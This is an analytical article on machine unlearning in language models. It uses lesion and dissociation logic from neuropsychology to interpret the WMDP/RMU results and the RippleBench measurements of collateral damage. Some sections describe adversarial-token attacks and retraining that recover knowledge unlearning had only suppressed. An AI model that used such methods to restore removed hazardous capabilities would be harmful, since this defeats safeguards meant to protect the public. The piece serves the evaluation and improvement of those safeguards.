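# What the side effects of knowledge unlearning show about separable abilities in language models

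## What removing knowledge from a model can show about its abilities

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Most current work concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which acquire facts and skills by learning to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers mostly want unlearning for practical reasons, such as when a model has learned hazardous biology, someone's private details or a copyrighted book.

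If researchers remove a model's knowledge of virology and it can still do algebra, its algebra probably did not depend on that knowledge. If it also loses its knowledge of immunology, that side effect could mean that the two bodies of knowledge share something inside the network, or that the removal method was imprecise. Telling these explanations apart could show which of the model's abilities are separable, but test scores alone are not enough to do it.

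### Why test scores are not enough

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, which are standard tests developers use to compare models. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school, university and professional subjects; others test mathematics or programming. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. On a core set of five benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models, compared with the usual 40 to 60% for human intelligence tests. Krakauer's sample is small, but Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a similar pattern in 156 models and ten benchmarks,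 with one factor accounting for 75% of the variation.

Scores that rise together across benchmarks don't establish that each model has one general ability which it applies to everything. Krakauer lists other explanations: later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and laboratories tune their models to the known benchmarks. Any of these would make scores rise together even if programming and history shared no mechanisms inside the network.

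A larger sample also would not close the logical gap between explaining how individuals differ and explaining how any one of them works. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) makes this point about human intelligence. A statistical model of differences between people can explain why Einstein outscores John, but not how Einstein produces his answers, however many times it is replicated on new groups of people. Similarly, top speed and stereo quality go together across the cars on the market because expensive cars have more of both, but removing a car's stereo does not slow it down.

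Removing knowledge from a model roughly amounts to a lesion, which is damage to one part of a system. A lesion allows a direct test of whether two abilities in that system depend on the same parts.

### Dissociation, and what it fails to prove

Neuropsychologists have used this logic for decades to study people with brain injuries, and they call it a dissociation when a patient loses one ability but keeps another. A well-known case is J.B.R., an electronics student who developed herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection, in 1980 at age 23. Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, showed him 48 pictures of animals and plants and 48 of inanimate objects, whose names were about equally common in speech. His scores on intelligence tests were average, but he identified 6% of the living things, compared with 90% of the objects. He defined a briefcase as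 a "small case used by students to carry papers" but said "don't know" when asked about a parrot.

J.B.R.'s case is less clear-cut than the headline numbers suggest. He also had dense amnesia, and when Warrington and Shallice tested him on 26 categories of words, the damage did not follow the line between living and nonliving things. He defined 10 of 12 body parts but only 2 of 12 musical instruments and 1 of 12 precious stones. "Living things" was therefore the researchers' approximate label for his deficit, and "biology" may likewise only approximately describe what has been removed from a model.

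A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate systems, because one task may be harder than the other. Perhaps animals are harder to tell apart than tools, so any damage to a single store of knowledge would impair the ability to identify animals first. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), cites an example from a 1988 book by Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer a separate brain system for rare words. Shallice calls this a resource artefact. The damaged system has less capacity left, so the more demanding task suffers first.

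The traditional remedy is to find a second patient with the reverse pattern, which makes a double dissociation. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, cite two people with strokes who, unlike J.B.R., did better with living things than with objects. This would not be expected if living things were simply harder.

Shallice showed that two patients can have opposite patterns of impairment even if both tasks depend on a single system. In a made-up example, performance on Task I holds up well under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on Task II declines steadily. A mildly injured patient scores 90 on Task I and 70 on Task II, and a severely injured patient scores 10 and 30. Each patient is better at a different task, but they differ only in how much damage they have, and the second patient is worse at both tasks. The safer requirement,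 as Davies sets it out, compares the patients on the same task. The first must beat the second on Task I, and the second must beat the first on Task II. One system with one kind of capacity cannot produce that pattern, as long as further damage never improves performance.

Likewise, if removing biology knowledge from a model leaves its mathematical ability intact, the result is a one-way dissociation, and the difficulty objection applies in full. A stronger design would remove biology from one copy of the model and another subject from a second copy, then compare the two copies on each test.

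Even a proper double dissociation can have explanations other than separable components. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examined an artificial neural network that had no separable components and pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Cutting its feed-forward connections, which ran from spelling to meaning, hurt its reading of abstract words more, while cutting its recurrent connections, which fed activity back into the network, hurt its reading of concrete words more. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones.

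The network did have two sets of connections, and the lesions found them, but neither set was a store of abstract words, as people would usually have inferred from the result. Davies reasonably concludes that a double dissociation shifts the balance between competing explanations, as evidence does in any other science, but doesn't prove one of them.

The most important objection for unlearning is that the ability a network loses can depend on how it is damaged. Guest and colleagues reran a published simulation of how people store knowledge of objects, damaging the network in several ways. In one replication, adding random noise to the connection weights hurt the naming of animals more than the naming of artefacts, while severing connections hurt naming in general. When they trained the same network on an earlier version of the training items, severing connections hurt the naming of artefacts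 more than the naming of animals. The category that suffered therefore also depended on statistical quirks of the training items, such as how many features each item had.

Researchers have also applied lesions to language models. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five models with about a billion parameters each. They found that damage to the attention components, which move information between positions in a text, caused a different mixture of language symptoms from damage to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), silencing small sets of whole attention heads produced specific impairments, but the sets for different impairments overlapped heavily.

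### How unlearning works

In those experiments, researchers choose a place in the network and see which ability breaks. In unlearning, they choose the knowledge to remove, and an optimization procedure determines which weights change. Unlearning is therefore a selective lesion aimed at a function, and no one directly decides where in the network the damage occurs.

The procedure needs a forget set, which holds the texts or questions whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set, which holds those whose knowledge should stay. The forget set might contain, for example, papers on the topics covered by WMDP, a benchmark of proxy questions for hazardous knowledge. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) point out in *RippleBench* that researchers tend to take the retain set from a generic source such as MMLU, with no stated relation to the forget set. Neither set then covers neighboring knowledge,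 the harmless material close in subject to the target, so it goes unmeasured.

Most methods start from the loss, the quantity that ordinary training pushes down. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is the average surprise of the model at each token, given the tokens before it:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Papers often report $L$ as perplexity, $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Low perplexity on ordinary text is a rough sign that a model still produces normal language after unlearning. Perplexity is a poor measure of knowledge because few tokens in a text depend on any particular fact.

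The crudest method, gradient ascent, is training in reverse: it adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the process can continue until the model produces nonsense on every subject. Gradient difference adds a counterweight. It minimizes

$$-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, with the number $\lambda$ setting how much the second goal counts. Negative preference optimization instead changes the forget term, so that the push weakens as the forget texts become less probable than they were under the original model. Other methods, including one called RMU, work on the network's internal activations and leave the predicted text out of the forget term.

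A little algebra shows where collateral damage, meaning any unintended loss, comes from. Take some third text $N$ that belongs to neither set. After one small gradient-difference step of size $\eta$, its loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_N \approx \eta\left(\nabla L_N\cdot\nabla L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda\,\nabla L_N\cdot\nabla L_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

where each $\nabla L$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. If the first product is large, the text depends on the weights in much the same way as the forget set does, and the step harms it. The second product offers protection, but only to the extent that the text resembles the retain set in the same sense. An introductory virology chapter is likely to do badly on both counts when the retain set consists of general trivia.

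Damage to neighboring knowledge after unlearning has two possible causes. The two bodies of knowledge may be entangled, meaning that they share representations, pathways or parameters in the network, or the retain set may not have protected the neighboring knowledge.

### Three questions for each experiment

The history of lesion studies suggests asking three questions about every unlearning experiment. What survived? Does the loss reflect the model's structure or the crudeness of the method? Did the researchers remove the knowledge or only suppress it?

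The question of what survived needs a common scale, because tests differ in how far a score can fall. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a drop from 45% to 25% wipes out everything the test can detect. A drop from 85% to 65% has the same size in points and leaves most of the ability standing. Above-chance loss corrects for this:

$$\text{above-chance loss} = \frac{\text{before} - \text{after}}{\text{before} - \text{chance}}$$

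If a hypothetical model scores 65% on biology before unlearning and 35% after, and chance is 25%, its above-chance loss is 30/40, or 75%. If its history score falls from 75% to 70%, that loss is 5/50, or 10%. The measure becomes erratic when the first score is close to chance, because the denominator is near zero. It also doesn't resolve Shallice's objection, because two tests on the same scale can still differ in difficulty, and the harder one may drop first under any kind of damage.

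Researchers can test whether damage comes from the model or the unlearning method by running several methods on one model, or by changing only the retain set. Damage that appears under every method is better evidence of entanglement than damage that appears under only one, which that method probably caused. It still isn't conclusive, because methods that share a retain set or a training recipe may share its faults.

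Removal means that the information is no longer in the weights. Under suppression, the information is still there but the model does not express it, much as a person might keep a secret or fail to recall a familiar name. Rinberg and colleagues contrast unlearning with refusal training, which teaches a model to avoid certain outputs but leaves the underlying capability in place. Unlearning aims to remove the capability itself. A low score on the forget topic can't show whether it succeeded, because removal and suppression both produce low scores. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem. Warrington and Shallice weigh whether patients' stored knowledge has degraded or has lost its connection to sight or speech. Researchers working with a model have more options than a clinician, because they can inspect its activations, or retrain it on some of the missing facts and check whether the others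 return.

What the surviving abilities can show depends on whether unlearning removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Suppose a model fails every virology question after unlearning but still reasons well about medicine. This shows that the medical reasoning doesn't need the virology knowledge only if that knowledge is gone from the weights. If it is still there, the medical reasoning may be using it, and the experiment has separated the two only in the model's output.

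## The 2024 experiment that removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge

Much of the later research on unlearning hazardous knowledge builds on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tried to remove knowledge useful for biological attacks and cyberattacks from three language models without harming anything else. Afterwards the models did little better than guessing on the targeted questions and kept nearly all of their average score across other subjects. But they also lost most of their knowledge of introductory virology and about half of their knowledge of computer security, neither of which the researchers had meant to remove.

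### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

The study's test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it, because a public answer key to questions about how to make a weapon would help people make one.

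Research on making existing pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses, so a model that knows little about the research should also lack much of the knowledge needed to develop new viruses. Neighbors of the most sensitive information include chemistry questions about synthesis or procurement that fall just short of it. The components of a cyberweapon include a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and a model that knows little about these parts is less help in assembling the whole.

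At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The team removed any that seemed too sensitive to publish, but kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Zephyr-7B, the smallest of the three models, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem to be a good proxy, at least for more dangerous questions of the same general kind.

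WMDP's design also made the experiment a hard test of separability, because the model was supposed to lose some knowledge of virology and keep the rest. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard: general biology at the bottom, bioweapons at the top, and a middle level that includes expert virology and techniques for reconstructing viruses. WMDP covers the middle level, and 228 of its questions are about "dual-use virology", which has both peaceful and harmful uses.

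The team unlearned biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they were less sure that the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry would justify the loss of general ability in the models. The chemistry questions therefore became a useful control, since they were also hazardous and had the same format.

### How the method disrupts a model

Li and colleagues called their method Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model to distort these activations on hazardous text while keeping them the same on other text.

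The biology forget set was a collection of research papers that the question writers had drawn on. The cybersecurity forget set consisted of passages from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Another language model had rated each passage at least 9 out of 10 for offensive hacking content. Neither set contained the WMDP questions, so any fall in the scores had to come from unlearning the related texts.

Training starts by picking a random direction $u$ in the space of activations, which then stays fixed. For each token $t$ of a forget text, the forget loss measures how far the activations at one chosen layer are from a multiple of $u$:

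$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{t\,\in\,\text{forget}}\;\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\rVert^2$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activations of the model being trained, and $c$ sets the size of the target. Since $u$ and $c$ are the same for every token, lowering this loss gives the later layers similar activations for all the tokens of a hazardous text. It also makes the activations unusually large, which Li and colleagues believe prevents the later layers from processing them.

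The retain loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, on text that should be unaffected:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t\,\in\,\text{retain}}\;\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2$$

Training minimizes $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain text gets. The updates alternate between biology and cybersecurity.

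The team computed both losses at a fairly early layer, which was layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 in Yi-34B. They changed only the feed-forward weights in that layer and the two before it. The later layers kept their original weights, including whatever those weights store about viruses. In the terms Warrington and Shallice used for their patients, this looks more like impaired access to knowledge than damage to the stored knowledge itself.

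The first version of the study, from March 2024, used a method called CUT. It took the difference between the model's activations when prompted as a novice and when prompted as an expert, then pushed the activations for hazardous text in the novice direction to make the model respond as if it had never studied the subject. Further tests showed that a random direction worked just as well and that the performance came from the size of the activations. Li and colleagues therefore switched to random directions for RMU, the method in the final version, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. RMU works more by disrupting the model's activations on hazardous text than by turning an expert into a novice.

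The team used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain text. It had also gathered material closer to the forget text, such as general biology papers, but RMU worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text. Training on similar text tended to restore the knowledge that the forget loss was removing.

### What the three models lost and kept

In the first version of the study, whose figures differ slightly from the second's, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP biology and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. The model lost about 89% of its above-chance score on WMDP biology and about 4% on MMLU. Yi-34B fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on WMDP biology and from 72.9% to 69.0% on MMLU, losing about 88% and 8% of its above-chance scores.

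The next table shows each model's accuracy before and after RMU, with the above-chance loss in parentheses. The figures come from the published version. The four subjects in the middle are parts of MMLU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (target) | 63.7 → 31.2 (84%) | 75.3 → 30.7 (89%) | 74.8 → 34.0 (82%) |
| WMDP cybersecurity (target) | 44.0 → 28.2 (83%) | 49.7 → 29.0 (84%) | 52.0 → 30.8 (79%) |
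| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 (0%) | 58.6 → 55.4 (10%) | 55.2 → 54.7 (2%) |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 (11%) | 88.9 → 84.0 (8%) | 82.6 → 81.3 (2%) |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 (97%) | 57.2 → 22.3 (all) | 50.0 → 34.3 (63%) |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 (4%) | 63.0 → 57.0 (16%) | 64.0 → 67.0 (none) |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 (50%) | 84.0 → 46.0 (64%) | 80.0 → 58.0 (40%) |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 (3%) | 72.6 → 70.6 (4%) | 68.2 → 67.1 (3%) |

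The MMLU average, the usual measure of what a model retains after unlearning, obscures most of the collateral damage because a large loss in one subject barely changes it. Zephyr-7B lost 26.5 points in virology and 20 in computer security, but its average fell by only one point. If all 57 subjects counted equally, those two losses alone would lower the average by 0.8 points.

Differences in difficulty don't explain this pattern. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored about the same on virology (52.4%) and college computer science (50.0%). Afterwards, its virology score fell to chance level, while its computer science score dropped by one point. An even better comparison is between WMDP chemistry and cybersecurity, where the model began at 45.8% and 44.0%, and only the cybersecurity score fell.

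Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, report much the same result. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.2% to 29.7% and its chemistry score from 48.3% to 47.1%. They suggest that RMU may work better on some subjects than others, but a simpler explanation is that Li and colleagues never tried to remove chemistry knowledge with RMU.

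These scores are good evidence of a one-way dissociation between the targeted subjects and most of the rest of MMLU. They are weaker evidence about biology and cybersecurity separately, because Li and colleagues removed both from the same copy of each model. We can't tell from the scores whether removing biology alone would have left computer security intact.

The other unlearning methods in the study did far more harm to general ability. Li and colleagues tried three of them on Zephyr-7B, and the model lost between 21% and 53% of its above-chance score on MMLU, depending on the method. One of these, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), resembles a classical lesion because it shrinks weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It removed 35% of the above-chance score on WMDP biology and 53% on MMLU, although it should have done well if hazardous biology knowledge had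 been stored mostly in separate weights.

That result might mean that hazardous biology shares its weights with everything else. The same scores could also come from a poor adaptation of SSD, which was developed for image classifiers and which Li and colleagues had to adapt for language models. The comparison does show how much a subject's apparent separability depends on the method. Someone who tried only SSD would have concluded that hazardous biology was inseparable from college computer science, which lost 60%.

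Fluency also differed between methods. On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade conversations, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 7.33 to 7.10, while two of the other methods lowered it to 1.00 and 1.43. A model that can barely converse may fail a virology question even if its knowledge of virology is intact.

### Removing physics, law or economics

Li and colleagues also removed three ordinary subjects from Zephyr-7B, one at a time, and tested the model on a closely related subject each time. They chose subjects that seemed fairly separate from the rest of MMLU and used openly licensed textbooks as forget texts. The next table again gives above-chance losses in parentheses.

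| Subject removed | Its score | Neighbor to keep | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 (86%) | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 (56%) |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 (91%) | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 (74%) |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 (93%) | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 (21%) |

Unlearning law damaged jurisprudence almost as much as law itself, but unlearning economics left econometrics, its statistical side, mostly intact. Both results came from the same method on the same model, so the method's crudeness can't fully explain the damage, and the two pairs of subjects must also differ in some way. The model may use the same knowledge for law and jurisprudence, or questions in the two subjects may be worded similarly.

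The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Zephyr-7B initially scored only 9.6 points above guessing in mathematics, and unlearning physics lowered its score by 5.4 points. Li and colleagues describe this change as small, but it is more than half of what the model had to lose. With so low a starting score, a few questions either way would change that fraction considerably. Li and colleagues had also removed most equations and exercises from the physics textbooks, so the forget loss didn't train directly on much mathematics. Testing a stronger model would show more clearly whether a model can lose physics and keep its mathematics.

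Li and colleagues removed each subject from a separate copy of the model, so these tests come close to a double dissociation, the stronger design that neuropsychologists prefer. A proper double dissociation would also need each copy's scores on the subjects removed from the other copies, such as the economics score of the model without law. The paper reports only overall MMLU scores, which fell from 58.6% to 57.1% without physics, 54.5% without law and 55.0% without economics. These small drops suggest that most other subjects survived in each copy.

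Liu and colleagues used the same three pairs to test a method that leaves the model itself unchanged. A separate classifier checks whether each prompt concerns the forbidden subject. If it does, the system adds noise to the numbers that represent the prompt before the model processes them. Scores on the forbidden subjects fell to between 20.6% and 24.5%, while every neighbor's score stayed the same.

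This method may be the better tool in practice, but it doesn't disable part of the model as a lesion would. Its perfect scores show that a classifier can tell law questions from jurisprudence questions by their text, but they are no evidence that the two subjects are separable inside Zephyr-7B. The RMU scores that Liu and colleagues list for comparison match the earlier ones to the decimal, so they are probably not an independent replication.

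### Dangerous requests in place of exam questions

Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge narrowly, and a model can answer some WMDP questions from clues in their wording. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) evaluates written answers instead. It contains 3,000 dangerous requests, 500 in each of six scientific fields, and another language model judges whether each response violates a safety policy.

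After RMU, Mixtral-8x7B gave violating answers to 57.2% of biology requests, down from 79.2%. In the other five fields, the share changed by three percentage points or less, and in some it rose. Even medicine, which overlaps a good deal with biology, barely changed, from 84.2% to 83.2%. Zephyr-7B showed a weaker version of the pattern, with biology falling from 93.0% to 87.0%.

So the effect on written answers was also specific to biology, but much smaller than the effect on WMDP. Zephyr-7B did little better than guessing at WMDP biology and still gave a violating answer to 87% of the biology requests. The hazardous knowledge may still have been removed, because the requests test a model's compliance at least as much as its knowledge. Across all six fields, 37% of them are mainly for harmful writing, which may take little specialist knowledge, and a confident but wrong answer can still violate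 a policy.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning may harm performance on science-intensive tasks. Their evidence is thin. It consists of small drops in MMLU scores, from 58.1% to 57.1% for Zephyr-7B and from 68.2% to 67.1% for Mixtral-8x7B. Li and colleagues had already reported these drops, and MMLU includes law and many other subjects outside science. Supporting the conclusion would require scores on scientific tasks, and those in the subject breakdown show severe damage to virology but minor damage to college biology.

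### Signs that the knowledge was still there

Li and colleagues ran three checks on whether RMU had removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. In the first, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the model's activations. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing. This rules out the possibility that the model computes the answer internally but doesn't output it. But RMU scrambles the activations at an early layer, so the later weights could still hold the facts and never receive an input that retrieves them.

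The second check was an adversarial attack, in which an algorithm searches for a string of odd tokens that makes a model answer a question it would normally refuse. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. Li and colleagues tried only one question from each of the two fields, so the result is encouraging but doesn't measure how reliably the unlearned model resists such attacks.

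Unlike the first two checks, the third found that the unlearning could be undone. Li and colleagues used the first version of their method to unlearn cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B derives. When they then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered. The model might have learned the material afresh, since the forget set contained it, but later experiments retrained models on other facts and still recovered knowledge that RMU had suppressed. Li and colleagues had noted that RMU changed only three layers, and for that reason suggested that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

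If RMU only suppressed the model's virology knowledge, the scores on college biology questions don't show that the model answers them without that knowledge. Its early activations stay close to normal on those questions, so it can still use any virology knowledge stored in its later layers.

### Was virology inseparable or just unprotected?

The training included nothing specifically meant to preserve introductory virology. The forget set consisted of research papers about dangerous viruses, which must also contain plenty of ordinary virology, and the forget loss treats every token in them alike. The retain set, Wikitext, consisted of Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with this retain set, RMU cannot distinguish exactly what to unlearn from what to keep. The training would probably have damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology even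 if the model stored it quite separately from hazardous virology.

A lack of protection can't be the full explanation, though, because college biology had no special protection either and kept at least 89% of its above-chance score in all three models. Li and colleagues also measured the size of Yi-34B's activations during training. It rose sharply on the hazardous papers after about 200 steps but stayed close to normal on general biology papers, which were not used in training. So by layer 15, the model already represented the two kinds of biology differently enough for RMU to affect one and mostly spare the other.

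That comparison leaves out the difficult cases. The team used keywords to exclude the topics of the WMDP questions from its general biology papers, which would have filtered out much of virology. The result shows that hazardous virology can be separated from biology in general, but not whether it can be separated from the virology in an introductory course. The comparison also covers only two or three subjects, too few to show how the damage depends on how closely a subject is related to the removed knowledge. Later studies measured this in more detail.

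The cybersecurity results give some support to the idea that the choice of texts caused the damage to related knowledge. Above-chance scores fell by 40 to 64% in computer security and by 63 to 100% in virology. The team had filtered the cybersecurity forget set passage by passage, keeping only passages with detailed offensive content, but used biology papers without a comparable filter. The cleaner forget set may explain the smaller loss, but the evidence is weak because the two fields differ in many other ways.

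The settings may also have mattered. Mixtral-8x7B and Yi-34B had the same value of $c$, but the weight $\alpha$ on the retain loss was 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B and 350 for Yi-34B. Mixtral-8x7B kept more of its virology, computer security and college biology knowledge, and slightly more of the hazardous knowledge. If the weight caused the difference, part of the collateral damage came from how strongly the team weighted forgetting against retention. But the two models differ in other ways, including the size of their activations, and Li and colleagues did not report how virology scores changed with the weight within one model.

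Li and colleagues chose Wikitext as the retain text, which is meant to preserve the model's other knowledge, because text closer to the target tended to bring the hazardous knowledge back. This was despite the general biology papers excluding both the forget papers and the hazardous topics. If so, the hazardous and general knowledge share something, and training on one can restore it for both. This is the best evidence that the two are really entangled, but the team mentions it as a practical matter and gives no figures, so it's hard to know how strong the evidence is.

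On balance, the lack of introductory virology in the retain set is enough to explain the loss of virology, and the study gives little reason to think the loss was unavoidable. To settle the question, researchers would need to add introductory virology to the retain set and check whether a model can keep it and still fail the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues released their unused biology papers to help others make unlearning more precise, but the same keyword filter probably removed much of the virology this test would need.

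## How damage falls off with distance from the removed topic

The 2024 study used MMLU's virology and college biology sections to show that RMU badly damaged performance in virology but mostly spared college biology. Two subjects are too few to show how damage changes with distance from the removed material. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to measure this. The benchmark, released in December 2025 and later revised, tests a model on tens of thousands of topics, ordered by how closely each relates to what the unlearning targeted.

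### From a hazardous question to its neighbors

The basic quantity is the knowledge-delta, which is the accuracy a model loses on one topic. If $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the unlearned one and $U(\theta, c)$ is the accuracy of a model on questions about topic $c$, then

$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

The ripple curve gives the average knowledge-delta of all topics $c'$ at distance $x$ from a removed topic $c$:

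$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\left[\Delta(c')\right]$$

For example, if accuracy on topics at distance 50 falls from 70% to 64%, then $R(50)$ is 6 percentage points. When removing hazardous knowledge, a good result would be a large loss close to the target and a small one far away. Rinberg and colleagues do not specify how quickly the curve should fall in between.

The topics come from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A language model names the main topic of each question. For example, the topic of a question about how anthrax toxin is produced is *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax. A search system then ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to that topic, and an article's rank is its distance. Finally, the language model extracts five to ten facts from each article and turns them into five multiple-choice questions.

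The list for one of these topics, *2001 anthrax attacks*, shows how rough this measure is. The nearest article is *Anthrax weaponization*, followed by *Bruce Edwards Ivins* (the FBI's suspect), *Bacillus anthracis*, *2003 ricin letters*, *1995 France bombings*, *2000 millennium attack plots* and, at distance 7, *23andMe data leak*. The third neighbor is about microbiology and the fifth is about conventional terrorism. Influenza has so many Wikipedia articles that even an article at distance 400 may be about closely related biology. The curve averages over all these cases.

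Rinberg and colleagues checked the ranking by asking crowd workers which of two articles was more closely related to a topic. The workers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97% of the time when one article was in the top ten and the other was far away, but only about half the time when both were distant. The ranking is therefore informative about broad bands of distance, but probably not about small differences in rank.

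The finished benchmark has 584 seed topics, which come from WMDP questions, and 352,961 questions about 70,706 topics. Many articles are neighbors of several seeds, so each question enters the averages nearly eight times, usually at different distances. This probably makes the curve flatter than it should be. The unlearning targeted all the seeds together, so an article at distance 600 from anthrax and distance 3 from smallpox is a near neighbor of the removed material, yet its losses also count as damage at distance 600. Rinberg and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping only the smallest distance for each article, which would suit this experiment better.

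### Eight methods on one model

The unlearned models came from a public collection, LLM GAT's *Model Tampering Evals*. It contains 64 versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model with eight billion parameters. Each of eight unlearning methods has eight checkpoints, which are copies saved at regular intervals during training.

One of the methods is Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, designed to make a model write about a subject as a novice would. They put a phrase such as "As an expert in bioweapons:" before a hazardous text and record the probability that the model gives each next token $x_t$. They do the same with a phrase about a novice. The target for the new model is

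$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t) \propto P(x_t)\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{novice})}{P(x_t \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where every probability also depends on the preceding text. Tokens that the expert phrase makes more likely lose probability, and $\eta$ sets how much. Training then adjusts small matrices added to the early layers until the model matches this target on hazardous text and its original probabilities on retain text. The forerunner of RMU used a similar contrast between novice and expert, but applied it to activations instead of output probabilities.

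Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) is meant to make unlearning hard to undo by training the model against a simulated adversary who tries to restore the knowledge through further training. The other methods are gradient difference (GradDiff); RMU; RMU with adversarial training (RMU+LAT); representation noising (RepNoise), which pushes activations on hazardous text toward random noise; representation rerouting (RR), also called circuit breaking; and PB&J, which removes directions associated with the target from the activations.

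The table gives the scores that LLM GAT reports for each method's best checkpoint. Guessing would score 25% on the first two tests, and the minimum score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, is 1.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 64% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 61% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 59% | 7.1 |
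| PB&J | 31% | 63% | 7.8 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 60% | 7.1 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 52% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 54% | 1.2 |

On RippleBench, the original model's accuracy stays high at every distance from the removed topic. After unlearning with ELM, accuracy is low near the target and recovers smoothly with distance. RR and PB&J leave accuracy on distant topics close to the original level. After GradDiff and TAR, accuracy on the nearest topics is more than 25% below the original, and the drop persists at every distance.

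According to LLM GAT, the GradDiff and TAR models often struggled with basic fluency, and their MT-Bench scores are barely above the minimum. A model in that state loses accuracy on all sorts of subjects, so those two persistent drops are not evidence that hazardous biology is entangled with everything else. The same kind of failure appears in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), which classes 13 unlearned checkpoints across four models as globally destructive. Of those, 11 had fallen to chance on general questions.

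The curves also depend on when training stops. RMU lowered accuracy steadily from one checkpoint to the next, while ELM caused a sharp early drop near the target that later partly reversed. If the model's WMDP scores stayed low while its knowledge of nearby topics recovered, the damage that reversed was a temporary effect of training that forgetting did not require.

### The gap beside the tested questions

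After unlearning with most of the methods, the models scored much better on topics at distance 1 than on WMDP. In an earlier draft, based on about a seventh as many questions, Rinberg and colleagues found a gap even at distance 0, where the new questions cover the same topics as WMDP. They concluded that unlearning creates "sharp discontinuities rather than smooth gradients", and that the damage depended more on whether a topic was in WMDP than on distance. In the revised version, they describe a gradual recovery. The two descriptions are compatible if scores rise sharply just outside the WMDP questions and then gradually with distance.

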